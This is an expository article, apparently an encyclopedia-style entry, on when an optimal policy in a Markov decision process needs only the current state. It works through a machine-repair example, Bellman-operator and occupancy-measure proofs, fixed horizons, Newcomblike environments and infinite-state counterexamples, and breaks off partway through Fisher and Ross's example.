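# When an optimal policy in a Markov decision process needs only the current state

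## Markov decision processes and kinds of policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step when the outcomes of its actions are partly random. At each step the agent sees the current state of its surroundings and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Operations researchers use MDPs to decide when to replace equipment or restock a warehouse. Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, uses the MDP as its basic description of a task.

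Nearly every textbook on MDPs includes the result that some optimal policy depends only on the current state if the model is finite, the agent knows it completely, and the agent maximises expected total reward discounted at a fixed rate. If one of these conditions fails, the agent may need to keep track of the time, the reward earned so far or what it has learned, and sometimes it does best by randomising between actions.

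The theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argued that a many-stage decision problem needs only a rule stated in terms of the current state. Howard (2002) recalled developing policy iteration, a way of computing the best policy directly, after working on catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, set out the finite problem with discounting in its modern form and credited Howard with solving it.

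### A machine that wears out

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, had in mind a factory machine that produces items, develops faults and needs inspection or repair. A much simpler machine is enough here, one that is either good or worn. A good machine earns its owner 10 per period, and after each period it becomes worn with probability 0.5. The owner can only run a good machine, but can either run a worn one, which earns 4 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which costs 2 and makes it good for the next period.

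That is a complete MDP, with a set of states (good, worn), a set of actions (run, repair), a table of transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward for each step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also includes the probabilities of starting in each state.

A history consists of all the states, actions and rewards the agent has observed before making a choice, including the current state. For the machine, one history is good, run, 10; good, run, 10; worn, run, 4; worn, repair, −2; good. Grand-Clément omits rewards from histories, which makes no difference here because the owner can work them out from the states and actions. An owner who did not know the reward for each action would want to include them.

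A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each possible history, including histories that will never occur. As Solan's chapter *Markov Decision Problems* points out, a policy that never repairs still has to specify what the owner would do after a repair. Including these unused cases keeps the definition simple.

The return is the total reward of a run, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and with γ = 0.9 the first four periods of the history above contribute 10 + 9 + 3.24 − 1.458, or about 20.8. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. The machine's reward is never more than 10 in a period, so with this γ the return of a run cannot exceed 100.

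Two owners who follow the same policy will usually get different returns, because their machines wear out at different times. The standard objective is therefore the expected return, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The policy's value function gives this average for each starting state. Let G and W be the expected returns from a good and a worn machine. If the owner never repairs, a worn machine earns 4 at every step, so W = 4 + 0.9W, which gives W = 40. A good machine earns 10 and then stays good or becomes worn with equal chances, so G = 10 + 0.9(0.5G + 0.5 × 40), which gives G ≈ 50.9. If the owner always repairs a worn machine, the equation for W becomes W = −2 + 0.9G, and solving the two equations together gives G ≈ 62.8 and W ≈ 54.5. Repairing therefore gives a much higher expected return from both states.

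Whether always repairing beats never repairing depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.5, starting from a good machine, never repairing is worth 16 and always repairing is worth 15.2, because a repair reduces the immediate reward by 6 (2 paid and 4 forgone) and its benefit comes later. The two policies tie at exactly γ = 2/3. So a policy is best only for a particular objective, which includes γ.

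All these calculations used the numbers 0.5, 10, 4 and −2. An MDP is known if the agent has its transition probabilities and rewards before acting. The owner can know the MDP and still not know when the machine will wear out. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba described such knowledge as ranging from complete knowledge to total ignorance, with more information arriving as the process unfolds.

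The machine's history matters when its owner doesn't know how likely it is to wear out. Suppose the machine has been good for ten periods in a row. An owner who knows that it wears out with probability 0.5 can treat this as luck, with no bearing on the eleventh period. But if the owner doesn't know the probability, the streak is good evidence that it is low, and the owner should use that evidence.

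Blackwell studied a simple version of this question in a 1964 paper whose abstract Celebratio Mathematica reproduces. You observe a pair (x, y) and choose an action, and your income depends only on y and the action. Blackwell proved that if the pair comes from a known probability distribution, there is no point in letting the choice depend on x. Without that condition, using x sometimes helps. In an MDP, x corresponds to the past and y to the current state.

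### Four classes of policy

Grand-Clément sorts policies into four nested classes, each containing the one before it.

| Class | What the choice may depend on | Example for a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic stationary | The current state; one fixed action for each state | Always repair |
| Stationary | The current state; the choice may be random | Repair with probability 0.3, otherwise run |
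| Markov | The current state and the time step | Repair in even-numbered periods, run in odd ones |
| History-dependent | The whole history | Repair once the machine has been worn for three periods in a row |

The classes differ greatly in size. The machine has two deterministic stationary policies, always repair and never repair. Over the first ten periods it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic Markov policies, one choice for each period in which the machine might be worn. Deterministic history-dependent policies need a separate choice for every history that ends with a worn machine. There are 1,023 such histories in ten periods, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits, though many of them differ only after histories that cannot occur under them. The textbook result matters for computing policies because it reduces the search from deterministic history-dependent policies to deterministic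 stationary ones.

Randomness and memory are separate features of a policy. A history-dependent policy can be deterministic, like the one in the table, and a stationary policy can be random. Suppose the owner tosses a fair coin once, on the first day, to decide whether to always repair or never repair. Each of those two policies is stationary, but the mixture is not, because the owner has to remember the result of the toss. With γ = 0.9 and a good machine at the start, the mixture's expected return is the average of 62.8 and 50.9, about 56.8. An owner who instead tosses a coin every time the machine is worn follows a stationary policy, with an expected return of 59.5.

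Whether a Markov policy is also stationary depends on how the states are defined. Grand-Clément notes that a problem with a fixed number of periods can have a separate copy of each state for each period, such as "worn in period 3" and "worn in period 4". A Markov policy for the original problem is then a stationary policy for the enlarged one. More generally, any summary of the past can be added to the state, a technique called state augmentation, though this increases the number of states.

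### What the Markov property constrains

The word "Markov" in the model's name refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the environment's next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For example, repairing a worn machine makes it good whether it has been worn for one period or fifty. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes this property as a restriction on the state, which must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future.

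If a machine that has been repaired wears out with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, two good machines can have different chances of wearing out, so "good" and "worn" no longer describe the situation fully. Recording in the state whether the machine has been repaired solves this and gives four states instead of two. The state of Bellman's 1957 machine also recorded the past, as a list of how many items the machine had produced since the last inspection of each possible source of trouble.

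This altered machine also shows why the definition has to cover every policy. If the owner starts with a new machine and never repairs it, the 0.8 never applies, and the sequence of good and worn periods satisfies the Markov property. The property fails only once the owner starts making repairs. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, therefore reserves the term "Markov state" for observations that keep the property under every policy that chooses actions based on past information, and calls it a property of the system.

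An agent in an MDP is free to use its whole history when choosing actions. Suppose the owner of the original machine repairs it after three worn periods in a row. Someone who saw only the sequence of good and worn periods would notice that a worn machine's chance of becoming good depends on how long it has been worn. That dependence comes entirely from the owner's policy, because the machine's transition probabilities given its state and the owner's action have not changed. The question is whether using the history ever helps the agent.

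The Markov property alone does not determine whether an optimal policy needs only the current state. A machine's wear can be Markov whether or not its owner knows the wear probability, but an owner who doesn't know it has reason to remember past wear, which helps estimate the probability.

Papers use "Markovian" for different kinds of policy. For Grand-Clément, a Markovian policy may use the state and the period. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) uses the word the same way. Its "Markov strategies" have a step counter and no other memory, while "stationary", "memoryless" and "positional" all mean no memory at all. But in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), a Markovian policy gives action probabilities from the state alone, which the table calls a stationary policy. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), on training language models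 to reason, applies "Markovian RL" to an approach to training in which the history matters only through the current state and exploration stops when training does. The claim that "Markovian policies suffice" can therefore refer to policies with or without access to the period.

### Four separate questions

Asking whether the current state is enough runs together four questions, and they can have different answers in the same problem.

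An optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent makes a single decision, naming a whole number n and receiving a reward of 1 − 1/n. The next number always gives a larger reward, so no choice is best, though the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes. A policy within ε of the supremum of the achievable values is usually called ε-optimal, and in some problems only ε-optimal policies exist. Whether an optimal policy exists is a separate question from whether it needs memory. According to the abstract in Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell's 1970 paper on stationary policies proves that if there is an optimal policy, there is an optimal one that is stationary.

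If an optimal policy needs memory, the agent might have to remember the full history, a single bit, or a running total of its rewards.

An optimal policy may depend on the time step as well as the current state. A clock is a limited form of memory, since it runs the same way whatever the agent does and keeps no record of past states or actions. The machine's owner needs one when maximising total undiscounted reward over a fixed number of periods. With one period left, the owner should run a worn machine, since running earns 4 and repairing earns −2. With two left, running twice earns 8, and so does repairing and then running the good machine (−2 + 10). With three left, repairing first earns −2 plus the 17 that a good machine earns on average in two periods, or 15, while running first earns 4 + 8 = 12. The owner should therefore repair a worn machine early on and stop repairing near the end.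 No stationary policy does this, but the owner needs to remember only the date.

When a Markov decision process has infinitely many states, counting steps can help even if the process has no fixed end. *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (2021) gives an example where no deterministic stationary policy is optimal, but an agent that counts either its steps or its rewards can act optimally.

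The last question is whether the agent must randomise, which is separate from whether it needs a clock. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) illustrates the difference with agents whose goal is to keep entropy, a measure of uncertainty, low. In one example, every stationary policy fails, including randomised ones, but a policy that checks only whether the time step is odd or even succeeds. In another, every deterministic stationary policy fails, but a randomised stationary policy succeeds without a clock.

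## Finite, fully known processes with discounted reward

In a finite, known MDP with a discount factor γ below 1, where the agent sees the current state at every step, there is a deterministic stationary policy that does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, including randomised policies and policies that use the whole history. Grand-Clément calls this textbook result the fundamental theorem of MDPs. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* also use that name, though it is not quite standard.

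A problem can also have optimal policies that are not stationary. At γ = 2/3, where the machine's two deterministic stationary policies tie, a good machine is worth 21 and a worn one 12 whatever the owner does. Repairing only in even-numbered periods is therefore optimal, and so is waiting for three worn periods in a row before repairing. The theorem guarantees only that at least one deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

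A policy can be optimal from one starting state but not from others. Grand-Clément gives an example that works like a road that forks twice. An agent that goes left at the first fork must go left again to reach a prize, and one that goes right must go right again. "Always left" and "always right" are therefore both optimal from the first fork, even though "always left" would take the wrong turn on the right-hand road, which it never reaches. Averaging these two policies gives an agent that tosses a fair coin at every fork and reaches the prize only half the time. Grand-Clément calls a policy "uniformly optimal" only if it is optimal from every starting state, and the theorem guarantees that such a policy exists.

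### Proof by the Bellman operator

Let v be a guess at the worth of each state, one number per state. The Bellman operator T turns this guess into another one:

(Tv)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The result is the most an agent can expect if it acts for one period and then cashes in the next state at its guessed worth. For the machine at γ = 0.9 the formula becomes

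(Tv)(good) = 10 + 0.45 v(good) + 0.45 v(worn)

(Tv)(worn) = the larger of 4 + 0.9 v(worn) and −2 + 0.9 v(good)

Starting from a guess of zero for both states, applying T once gives 10 and 4, a second time gives 16.3 and 7.6, and a third gives about 20.8 and 12.7. The larger of the two increases shrinks each time because T is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together, as measured by the largest difference between them in any state.

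To see why, let u and v be two guesses that differ by at most d in any state. For a given state and action, the one-period calculation uses the same reward with either guess, so the rewards cancel when we compare the results. The results therefore differ by γ times the difference between two averages with the same weights, which is at most γd. If two lists of numbers differ by at most γd entry by entry, their largest entries also differ by at most γd, so taking the maximum over actions shows that Tu and Tv differ by at most γd in every state.

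T therefore has exactly one fixed point, a set of values V with TV = V. There cannot be two, because T would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that the fixed point exists and that repeatedly applying T converges to V from any starting guess. For the machine, the error shrinks by at least a tenth each time, so 83 applications starting from zero bring both values within 0.01 of those in V. This procedure is called value iteration and is a standard way to solve an MDP.

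Written out, TV = V is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The solution for the machine is the pair of values found earlier for always repairing, V(good) ≈ 62.8 and V(worn) ≈ 54.5. When the machine is worn, repairing now gives −2 + 0.9 × 62.8 ≈ 54.5, and running once more before repairing gives 4 + 0.9 × 54.5 ≈ 53.0. The larger of these equals V(worn), as the equation requires.

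A greedy policy picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Such an action exists because there are finitely many actions, and if several tie, any of them will do. The policy's value function satisfies the Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by the policy's own action, and so does V. This equation has only one solution, because the contraction argument for T also applies to a fixed policy. The greedy policy's expected return from every state s is therefore V(s), so a deterministic stationary policy achieves V.

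It remains to show that no history-dependent policy does better. Let σ be any policy at all and take any history that ends in state s at time t. Given this history, σ picks each action with some probability. For each action, the expected reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state is at most V(s), because V(s) is the maximum of exactly these quantities. An average of numbers that are at most V(s) is also at most V(s). So, whatever the history,

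E[ r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) | history ] ≤ V(s_t)

The rest is a matter of chaining these inequalities together. In the first period, E[r₀ + γV(s₁)] ≤ V(s₀). In the second, r₁ + γV(s₂) is on average no more than V(s₁), so putting it in place of V(s₁) gives E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂)] ≤ V(s₀). After H periods,

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) ] + γ^H E[ V(s_H) ] ≤ V(s₀)

V is bounded and γ^H tends to zero as H grows, so the last term on the left also tends to zero. The rest of the left side converges to the expected return of σ, which is therefore at most V(s₀).

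It may help to imagine a dealer who offers, in every period, 62.8 for a good machine or 54.5 for a worn one. The owner never gains by running the machine for another period and then selling, rather than selling now. Never selling doesn't help either, because it is worth almost the same as selling in the distant future, when the discounted sale price is close to zero. Using the machine's history doesn't help, because the dealer's price depends only on the machine's current condition.

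The argument also shows how much a bad policy loses. Relative to V, the owner loses 54.48 − 53.03 = 1.45 each time they run a worn machine. Suppose the owner waits until the third worn period in a row to repair. Starting with a good machine, the expected discounted number of times this owner runs a worn one is about 3.85. The total loss is 3.85 × 1.45 ≈ 5.6, so the policy returns about 57.2 instead of 62.8. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) quotes the general identity for two stationary policies under the name "performance difference".

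### Proof by occupancy measures

The 3.85 is one entry in the policy's occupancy measure, which records the discounted expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state:

ν(s, a) = Σ γ^t × (probability that the state is s and the action is a at time t)

The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the machine. (Some papers, including Mandal's, multiply by 1 − γ so that the total is 1.) The expected return is the sum of ν(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. However elaborate the policy is, its expected return depends on it only through these entries and is linear in them.

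The machine has three state-action pairs. Starting from a good machine at γ = 0.9, their occupancies are:

| Policy | Good | Worn, run | Worn, repair | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 1.82 | 8.18 | 0 | 50.9 |
| Always repair | 6.90 | 0 | 3.10 | 62.8 |
| Repair in the third worn period in a row | 4.51 | 3.85 | 1.64 | 57.2 |
| Repair a worn machine with probability 0.299 | 4.51 | 3.85 | 1.64 | 57.2 |

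The third and fourth rows are identical, although only the owner in the third has to count worn periods. The probability 0.299 comes from the third row, where repairs account for 1.64 of the worn machine's total occupancy of 3.85 + 1.64 = 5.49. In general, given the occupancy measure ν of any policy, the stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) / Σ ν(s, b), where the sum is over all actions b, has the same occupancy measure. If the original policy never visits s, any choice of action there works.

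The proof is a matter of bookkeeping. Write N(s) for the total occupancy of state s. A visit to s′ either happens at the start or follows a visit to some state one period earlier, so

N(s′) = (probability of starting in s′) + γ Σ ν(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where the sum is over all states s and actions a. These flow equations hold for every policy, with or without memory. By construction, ν(s, a) is N(s) times the stationary policy's probability of choosing a in s. Substituting this gives a set of linear equations for N that mention only the stationary policy, and that policy's own state occupancies solve the same equations. There is only one solution. If there were two, the absolute differences between them, added up over the states, would have to be at most γ times themselves, and so zero. The two policies therefore have the same occupancies and the same expected return.

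Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved a related result that needs no discounting. For any policy and starting state, there is a Markov policy that gives each state-action pair the same probability in every period as the original policy does. At each time t, the Markov policy takes each action with the probability that the original policy takes it, given the state at time t. For the owner who repairs in the third worn period in a row and starts with a good machine, the machine is worn in the fourth period with probability 0.875, and has been worn for exactly three periods with probability 0.5. The matching Markov policy therefore repairs a worn machine in the fourth period with probability 0.5/0.875, or 4/7, and never repairs in the second or third. With discounting, the probabilities can be summed over all periods to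 give a policy that does not depend on the time, but that policy matches only the discounted totals.

The matching stationary policy depends on where the process starts, as the lecture notes stress. Suppose an owner repairs the machine in the first period if it is worn then, and never repairs it afterwards. If the machine starts out good, this owner never repairs it, and the only stationary policy with the same occupancies is never to repair. If it starts out worn, the owner's expected return is −2 + 0.9 × 50.9 ≈ 43.8, whereas never repairing gives 40. Therefore, no single stationary policy reproduces this owner's returns from both states.

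So far the proof has replaced memory with randomisation. Linearity removes the need for randomisation too. In the machine's case, the flow equations leave a line segment of possible occupancy measures, with "never repair" at one end and "always repair" at the other. Every policy that starts from the good state, including every history-dependent one, has an occupancy measure on this segment. The policy of the owner who waits for the third worn period is about 53% of the way along. The discounted reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so it reaches its maximum at one of the ends, and both ends correspond to deterministic stationary policies.

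With more states the segment becomes a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a linear function on it reaches its maximum at a corner. A corner has at most as many non-zero entries as there are visited states, because each visited state has one flow equation. Every visited state needs at least one non-zero entry, because the policy must choose an action there. So each visited state has exactly one action, and the policy at a corner is deterministic.

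This gives an optimal policy for one starting state or one distribution over starting states. To get a single policy that is optimal from every state, we can choose the starting state at random, giving each state a positive probability. A history-dependent policy can follow whichever policy is best from the first state, so the best average return is the average of the best returns from each state. The deterministic stationary policy at the best corner achieves that average, which is possible only if it is optimal from every state.

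Occupancies also show what happens when the owner faces a constraint. Suppose the budget allows an expected discounted total of at most 2 repairs from a good start. Always repairing exceeds the limit, with a total of 3.10, and never repairing earns only 50.9. The best point on the segment has exactly 2 repairs and earns about 58.5. A stationary policy reaches it by repairing a worn machine with probability 0.41, and no deterministic stationary policy does as well within the limit. Derman and Strauch had constrained problems of this kind in mind, though with long-run averages instead of discounted totals.

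### Blackwell's principle of irrelevant information

Both proofs consider all periods at once. Blackwell's 1964 result about the pair (x, y), described earlier, explains why the past doesn't help with any single decision. The lecture notes *Dealing with observations* give a more general version that allows for chance. An agent sees S and Y, and its cost or reward depends on S, its action and a chance event W. If Y carries no information about W beyond what S provides (Y and W are conditionally independent given S), the agent loses nothing by ignoring Y.

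A card game that the notes use to illustrate decisions under partial information also illustrates this principle. A dealer shuffles four cards numbered 1 to 4, keeps one and gives one to a gambler. The gambler can fold, or challenge and win or lose a dollar depending on who has the higher card. Challenging is worth −1 on average with a 1, −1/3 with a 2, 1/3 with a 3 and 1 with a 4, so the gambler should challenge with a 3 or a 4. If the dealer shuffles all four cards properly each time, remembering earlier hands doesn't help the gambler predict the dealer's card, so the gambler can forget them. A glimpse that the dealer's card is below 3 does help, because a gambler with a 2 then knows that the dealer has the 1 and should challenge.

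When the sets are finite, each value of S has an action with the best expected outcome given S alone. Once S is known, also knowing Y doesn't change the probabilities of W, so for any pair of values of S and Y, a rule that uses both can't choose an action with a better expected outcome. Averaging over all the pairs shows that no such rule does better overall than choosing the best action for each value of S.

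In an MDP, S is the current state, Y is the past and W is the randomness that determines the next state. The principle applies directly to the last decision of a process with a fixed number of periods, because only its own reward follows. The best choice there needs only the state, so the expected reward of the last period is a function of the last state. The agent can then include that function in the reward of the second-to-last period and apply the principle again, and so on back to the start. Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, uses the same kind of backward induction to prove the fixed-horizon theorem that some deterministic Markov policy is optimal. The induction does not guarantee a stationary policy, because the function included in the reward can differ from period to period.

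### Why a fixed horizon needs a clock

The undiscounted machine, whose owner stops repairing near the end, is a case where it is different. The table extends the earlier sums to five periods, each time adding an action's reward to the best expected total for the periods after it:

| Periods left | Good machine | Worn: run now | Worn: repair now | Best choice when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −2 | Run |
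| 2 | 17 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 3 | 22.5 | 12 | 15 | Repair |
| 4 | 28.75 | 19 | 20.5 | Repair |
| 5 | 34.625 | 24.5 | 26.75 | Repair |

Repairing costs the owner 6 now, so it is worthwhile only if a good machine will be worth at least 6 more than a worn one next period. With one period to go after this one, the difference is exactly 6, which is why the two choices tie. The difference is 9 with two periods to go, 7.5 with three and 8.25 with four, and it approaches 8 as the number of periods grows. The owner should therefore repair whenever three or more periods are left, counting this one.

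An owner who can't track how many periods remain does noticeably worse. Starting from a worn machine with three periods to go, always repairing and never repairing are each worth 12, while the best plan is worth 15. Randomising barely helps, since the best stationary policy, which repairs a worn machine with probability 0.79 in every period, is worth about 12.3.

The optimal policy needs no clock because the discounted process has no last period and its transition probabilities and rewards never change. Each state therefore has the same value V in period 50 as in period 1. Discounting alone would not be enough. With γ = 0.9 and a last period, the first applications of T to a guess of zero give the optimal values for one, two and three periods left. The owner should run a worn machine with one or two periods left (with two, running is worth 7.6 and repairing 7) and repair it with three.

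Grand-Clément mentions an interpretation of the discount factor, dating back to the 1950s, that makes this easier to see. Suppose there is no discounting, but the factory closes down with probability 0.1 after each period, and a closed factory earns nothing. The expected total reward is the same as the discounted return with γ = 0.9. As long as the factory is open, the owner expects ten more periods, counting the present one, and knowing how long it has been running doesn't help predict how much longer it will stay open.

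### Where each assumption enters

| Assumption | Step that uses it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Markov dynamics | The one-period bound on σ has the same transition probabilities after every history; so do the flow equations | A machine with hidden wear: "When the observed state leaves something out" |
| Observed state | The greedy policy has to look up the current state to find its action | An owner who can't see the machine's condition: same section |
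| Known model | The agent needs P and r to compute V and find the greedy action | An owner who must learn the wear probability: "Unknown environments with a prior" |
| Additive expected reward | The one-period bounds add up to a bound on the return; the return is linear in the occupancy measure | An owner who dislikes risk: "Objectives about the spread of the total reward" |
| Discounting | T is a contraction; γ^H V(s_H) vanishes; total occupancy is finite | An owner who cares about the average per period: "Infinitely many states and long-run averages" |
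| Finitely many states and actions | Some action attains the maximum; V is bounded | An endless list of ever better actions: same section |
| No last period, unchanging P and r | One operator T serves every period | The fixed horizon above |
| Dynamics that respond to the action only | σ and the greedy policy face the same P and r | Environments that react to the policy, below |

Unlike the other assumptions, the assumption of a known model concerns identifying an optimal policy rather than whether one exists. If the owner doesn't know the wear probability, the MDP still has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, but the owner can't tell which policy that is.

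Some of the conditions are stronger than necessary. In exercises, Grand-Clément extends the theorem to infinite action sets that are compact (closed and bounded, in the simplest case), provided that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. Continuity guarantees that a best action exists, which is the only reason that step of the proof needs finiteness. The discount factor can also vary from state to state if it stays below 1, because T remains a contraction. Blackwell found the undiscounted case, γ = 1, "substantially more difficult" and approached it as the limit of discounted problems.

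### Environments that react to the policy

The last assumption in the table is easy to overlook because it is built into the usual notation. P(s′ | s, a) depends on the action but not on the probabilities with which the agent chose it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when rewards or transitions also depend directly on the policy. Its motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose that, in a trial, the car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it chose, and careful driving presumably does better. Once every driver knows that cars of this type are always careful, some will cut in front of them, and the trial's results no longer apply.

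The enlarged model is called a Newcomblike decision process, after Newcomb's problem from philosophy. A simpler example is Death in Damascus. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and you must choose a city. Death can predict your policy, including its probabilities, and chooses independently with the same probabilities. You receive 10 if you avoid him and 0 if you don't. If you choose Damascus with probability x, your expected reward is 20x(1 − x). Both deterministic policies are worth 0, and the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5.

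This breaks the occupancy proof because the expected reward is not linear in x. In an ordinary MDP with one state and no later decisions, the expected reward would be a straight line with its maximum at an endpoint, but here it is a curve that peaks in the middle.

The Bellman proof also fails, as Newcomb's problem shows. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, an agent takes either one box or two, and a predictor fills one of the boxes according to the agent's policy. An agent that always takes one box gets 10, but would get 15 by taking two against the same prediction. An agent that always takes two boxes gets 5. The best policy is always to take one box. The Bellman equation sets the best value equal to the value of the best action, but under this policy the best action, taking two boxes, is worth 15 while the policy is worth 10. Deviating for one period looks profitable only because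 the calculation holds the prediction fixed. The dealer in the machine example would face the same problem if the price of a machine depended on the owner's plans for it.

Two more parts of the theorem fail in Newcomblike processes. The optimal policy can depend on the starting state, and there may be no optimal policy if rewards jump when the policy changes slightly. An ordinary MDP still describes a situation with a predictor well enough if the predictor guesses the agent's action with some fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to anticipate.

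Learning algorithms have the same problem. Many estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the best one. Bell and colleagues proved that if such an algorithm settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that each action it takes is the best one given that the agent follows this policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, given enough exploration, only taking two boxes is ratifiable, so the learner ends up with a reward of 5 when it could have had 10.

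Mandal studies a related idea, performative reinforcement learning, in which deploying a policy π changes the environment into an MDP that depends on π, written M(π). This happens, for instance, when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the MDP it produces. The theorem still holds within M(π), where the dynamics are fixed, but a deterministic policy that is performatively stable may not exist. Stability is also a weaker goal than optimality. In Newcomb's problem, for example, always taking two boxes is stable but not optimal.

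Mandal instead draws a policy at random from a mixture before each run and asks whether some other policy would do better on average in the resulting environments. Mandal distinguishes two versions of this test, which weight states differently. Global stability weights the rival policy's possible gains in each state by the rival's own occupancy measure. Local stability uses the deployed policy's occupancy measure, so improvements in states that policy seldom visits hardly count. Even in an ordinary MDP, a policy can look good under this weighting because it avoids the states where it would do badly. A simple learning rule that shifts probability towards actions that have done well reaches local stability for any response of the environment, even a discontinuous one. Global stability is sometimes impossible, and Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture falls short of it by more than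 a fixed amount. If only the rewards react to the policy, the same kind of rule can bring the global shortfall as close to zero as desired. When the transitions react as well, Mandal proves a lower bound on the shortfall that grows with how much they can change.

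## Infinitely many states and long-run averages

The Bellman proof needs bounded rewards and finitely many actions in each state, but not finitely many states. A process can therefore have a countably infinite number of states and still have an optimal deterministic stationary policy if the agent discounts. Ross attributes this result to Blackwell in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, a 1967 Stanford report. Hordijk points out in *A Sufficient Condition for the Existence of an Optimal Policy* (1973) that there may be no optimal policy without bounded rewards.

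A finite process also has an optimal policy that needs only the current state when the agent maximizes average reward per period instead of discounted reward. The average is the limit, as T grows, of the expected total reward over the first T periods divided by T. If this ratio doesn't settle, the usual convention is to take the lowest value it keeps coming close to. Always repairing the machine averages 6, because a good machine earns 10 per period for two periods on average, and the repair takes a third period with a reward of −2, for a total of 18 over three periods. Never repairing averages 4.

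Rewards in any finite stretch of time do not affect the long-run average. An owner who neglects the machine for a thousand periods and always repairs it afterwards still averages 6. Blackwell finds a policy with the best average by studying discounted problems with γ close to 1. A finite process has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and one of them is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. That policy's discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches its average reward as γ approaches 1. The same policy also has the best average. For the machine, always repairing is optimal for every γ above 2/3.

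The theorem can fail when a process has infinitely many states and the agent cares about the average.

### A staircase without a top

Suppose an agent starts in state 1. In state n it can stay and earn 1 − 1/n, or move to state n + 1 and earn 0. Ross's report contains essentially this example, with costs instead of rewards.

Every deterministic stationary policy averages less than 1. If the policy stays in some state, the agent remains forever in the first such state it reaches. In state 10, for example, it averages 0.9. If the policy never stays, the agent earns nothing.

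A better policy stays n times in each state n and then moves. It spends n + 1 periods in state n and earns n − 1 there. Over the first N states it earns N(N − 1)/2 in N(N + 3)/2 periods, an average of (N − 1)/(N + 3). This average is 0.69 after ten states and 0.96 after a hundred, and it tends to 1. No policy can average more than 1, because every reward is below 1.

The agent has to track either how often it has stayed in the current state or what period it is, since under this plan it moves in periods 2, 5, 9, 14 and so on. Any schedule works if the moves never stop but their share of all periods shrinks to zero.

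Randomising can replace the memory. Suppose the agent stays in state n with probability 1 − 1/n. Its expected reward for a period in state n is then (1 − 1/n)². The agent eventually leaves every state, so n grows without limit and the expected reward per period approaches 1. This stationary policy therefore has a long-run average reward of exactly 1.

Taking the limit of discounted-optimal policies as γ approaches 1 fails here. Moving from state n to state n + 1 and staying there for ever is better than staying in state n exactly when γ > 1 − 1/n². At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy moves up to state 4 and stays there, and at γ = 0.999 it moves up to state 32. As γ approaches 1, the state where the policy stays goes to infinity. The limit of these policies therefore moves in every period and has an average reward of 0.

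Discounting can favor a policy with a worse average even when a deterministic stationary policy has the best one. In another of Ross's examples, an agent pays 1 per period until it takes an exit. If it leaves after n periods, it pays nothing for the next n periods and 2 per period from then on. Never leaving costs 1 per period on average, and leaving costs 2. But at γ = 0.9, never leaving has a discounted cost of 10, while leaving after 13 periods has a discounted cost of about 8.75, because the higher payments come so late. At every γ below 1, leaving late enough has a lower discounted cost than never leaving, so every discounted-optimal policy has an average cost of 2.

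The staircase has an optimal policy, but no deterministic stationary policy is optimal. If the rules are changed so that an agent that stays once must stay forever, no optimal policy exists, because stopping in state n gives a long-run average reward of 1 − 1/n and never stopping gives 0. Hordijk credits Maitra with the first example of this kind.

### Fisher and Ross's example

Derman had asked whether an agent ever needs a non-stationary policy when randomised stationary policies are allowed. Fisher and Ross showed that it can, in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes* (1968), by giving a process whose optimal policy is better than every stationary policy. Ross's 1967 report has a similar example with numbers that are easy to work through.

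An agent pays 1 in each period it spends at its base and nothing elsewhere, so it wants long trips away. From the base it goes to state 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays put. In state i it can either climb, which takes it to state i + 1 or back to the base with probability 1/2 each, or settle, after which it returns to the base with probability 2⁻ⁱ in each period.

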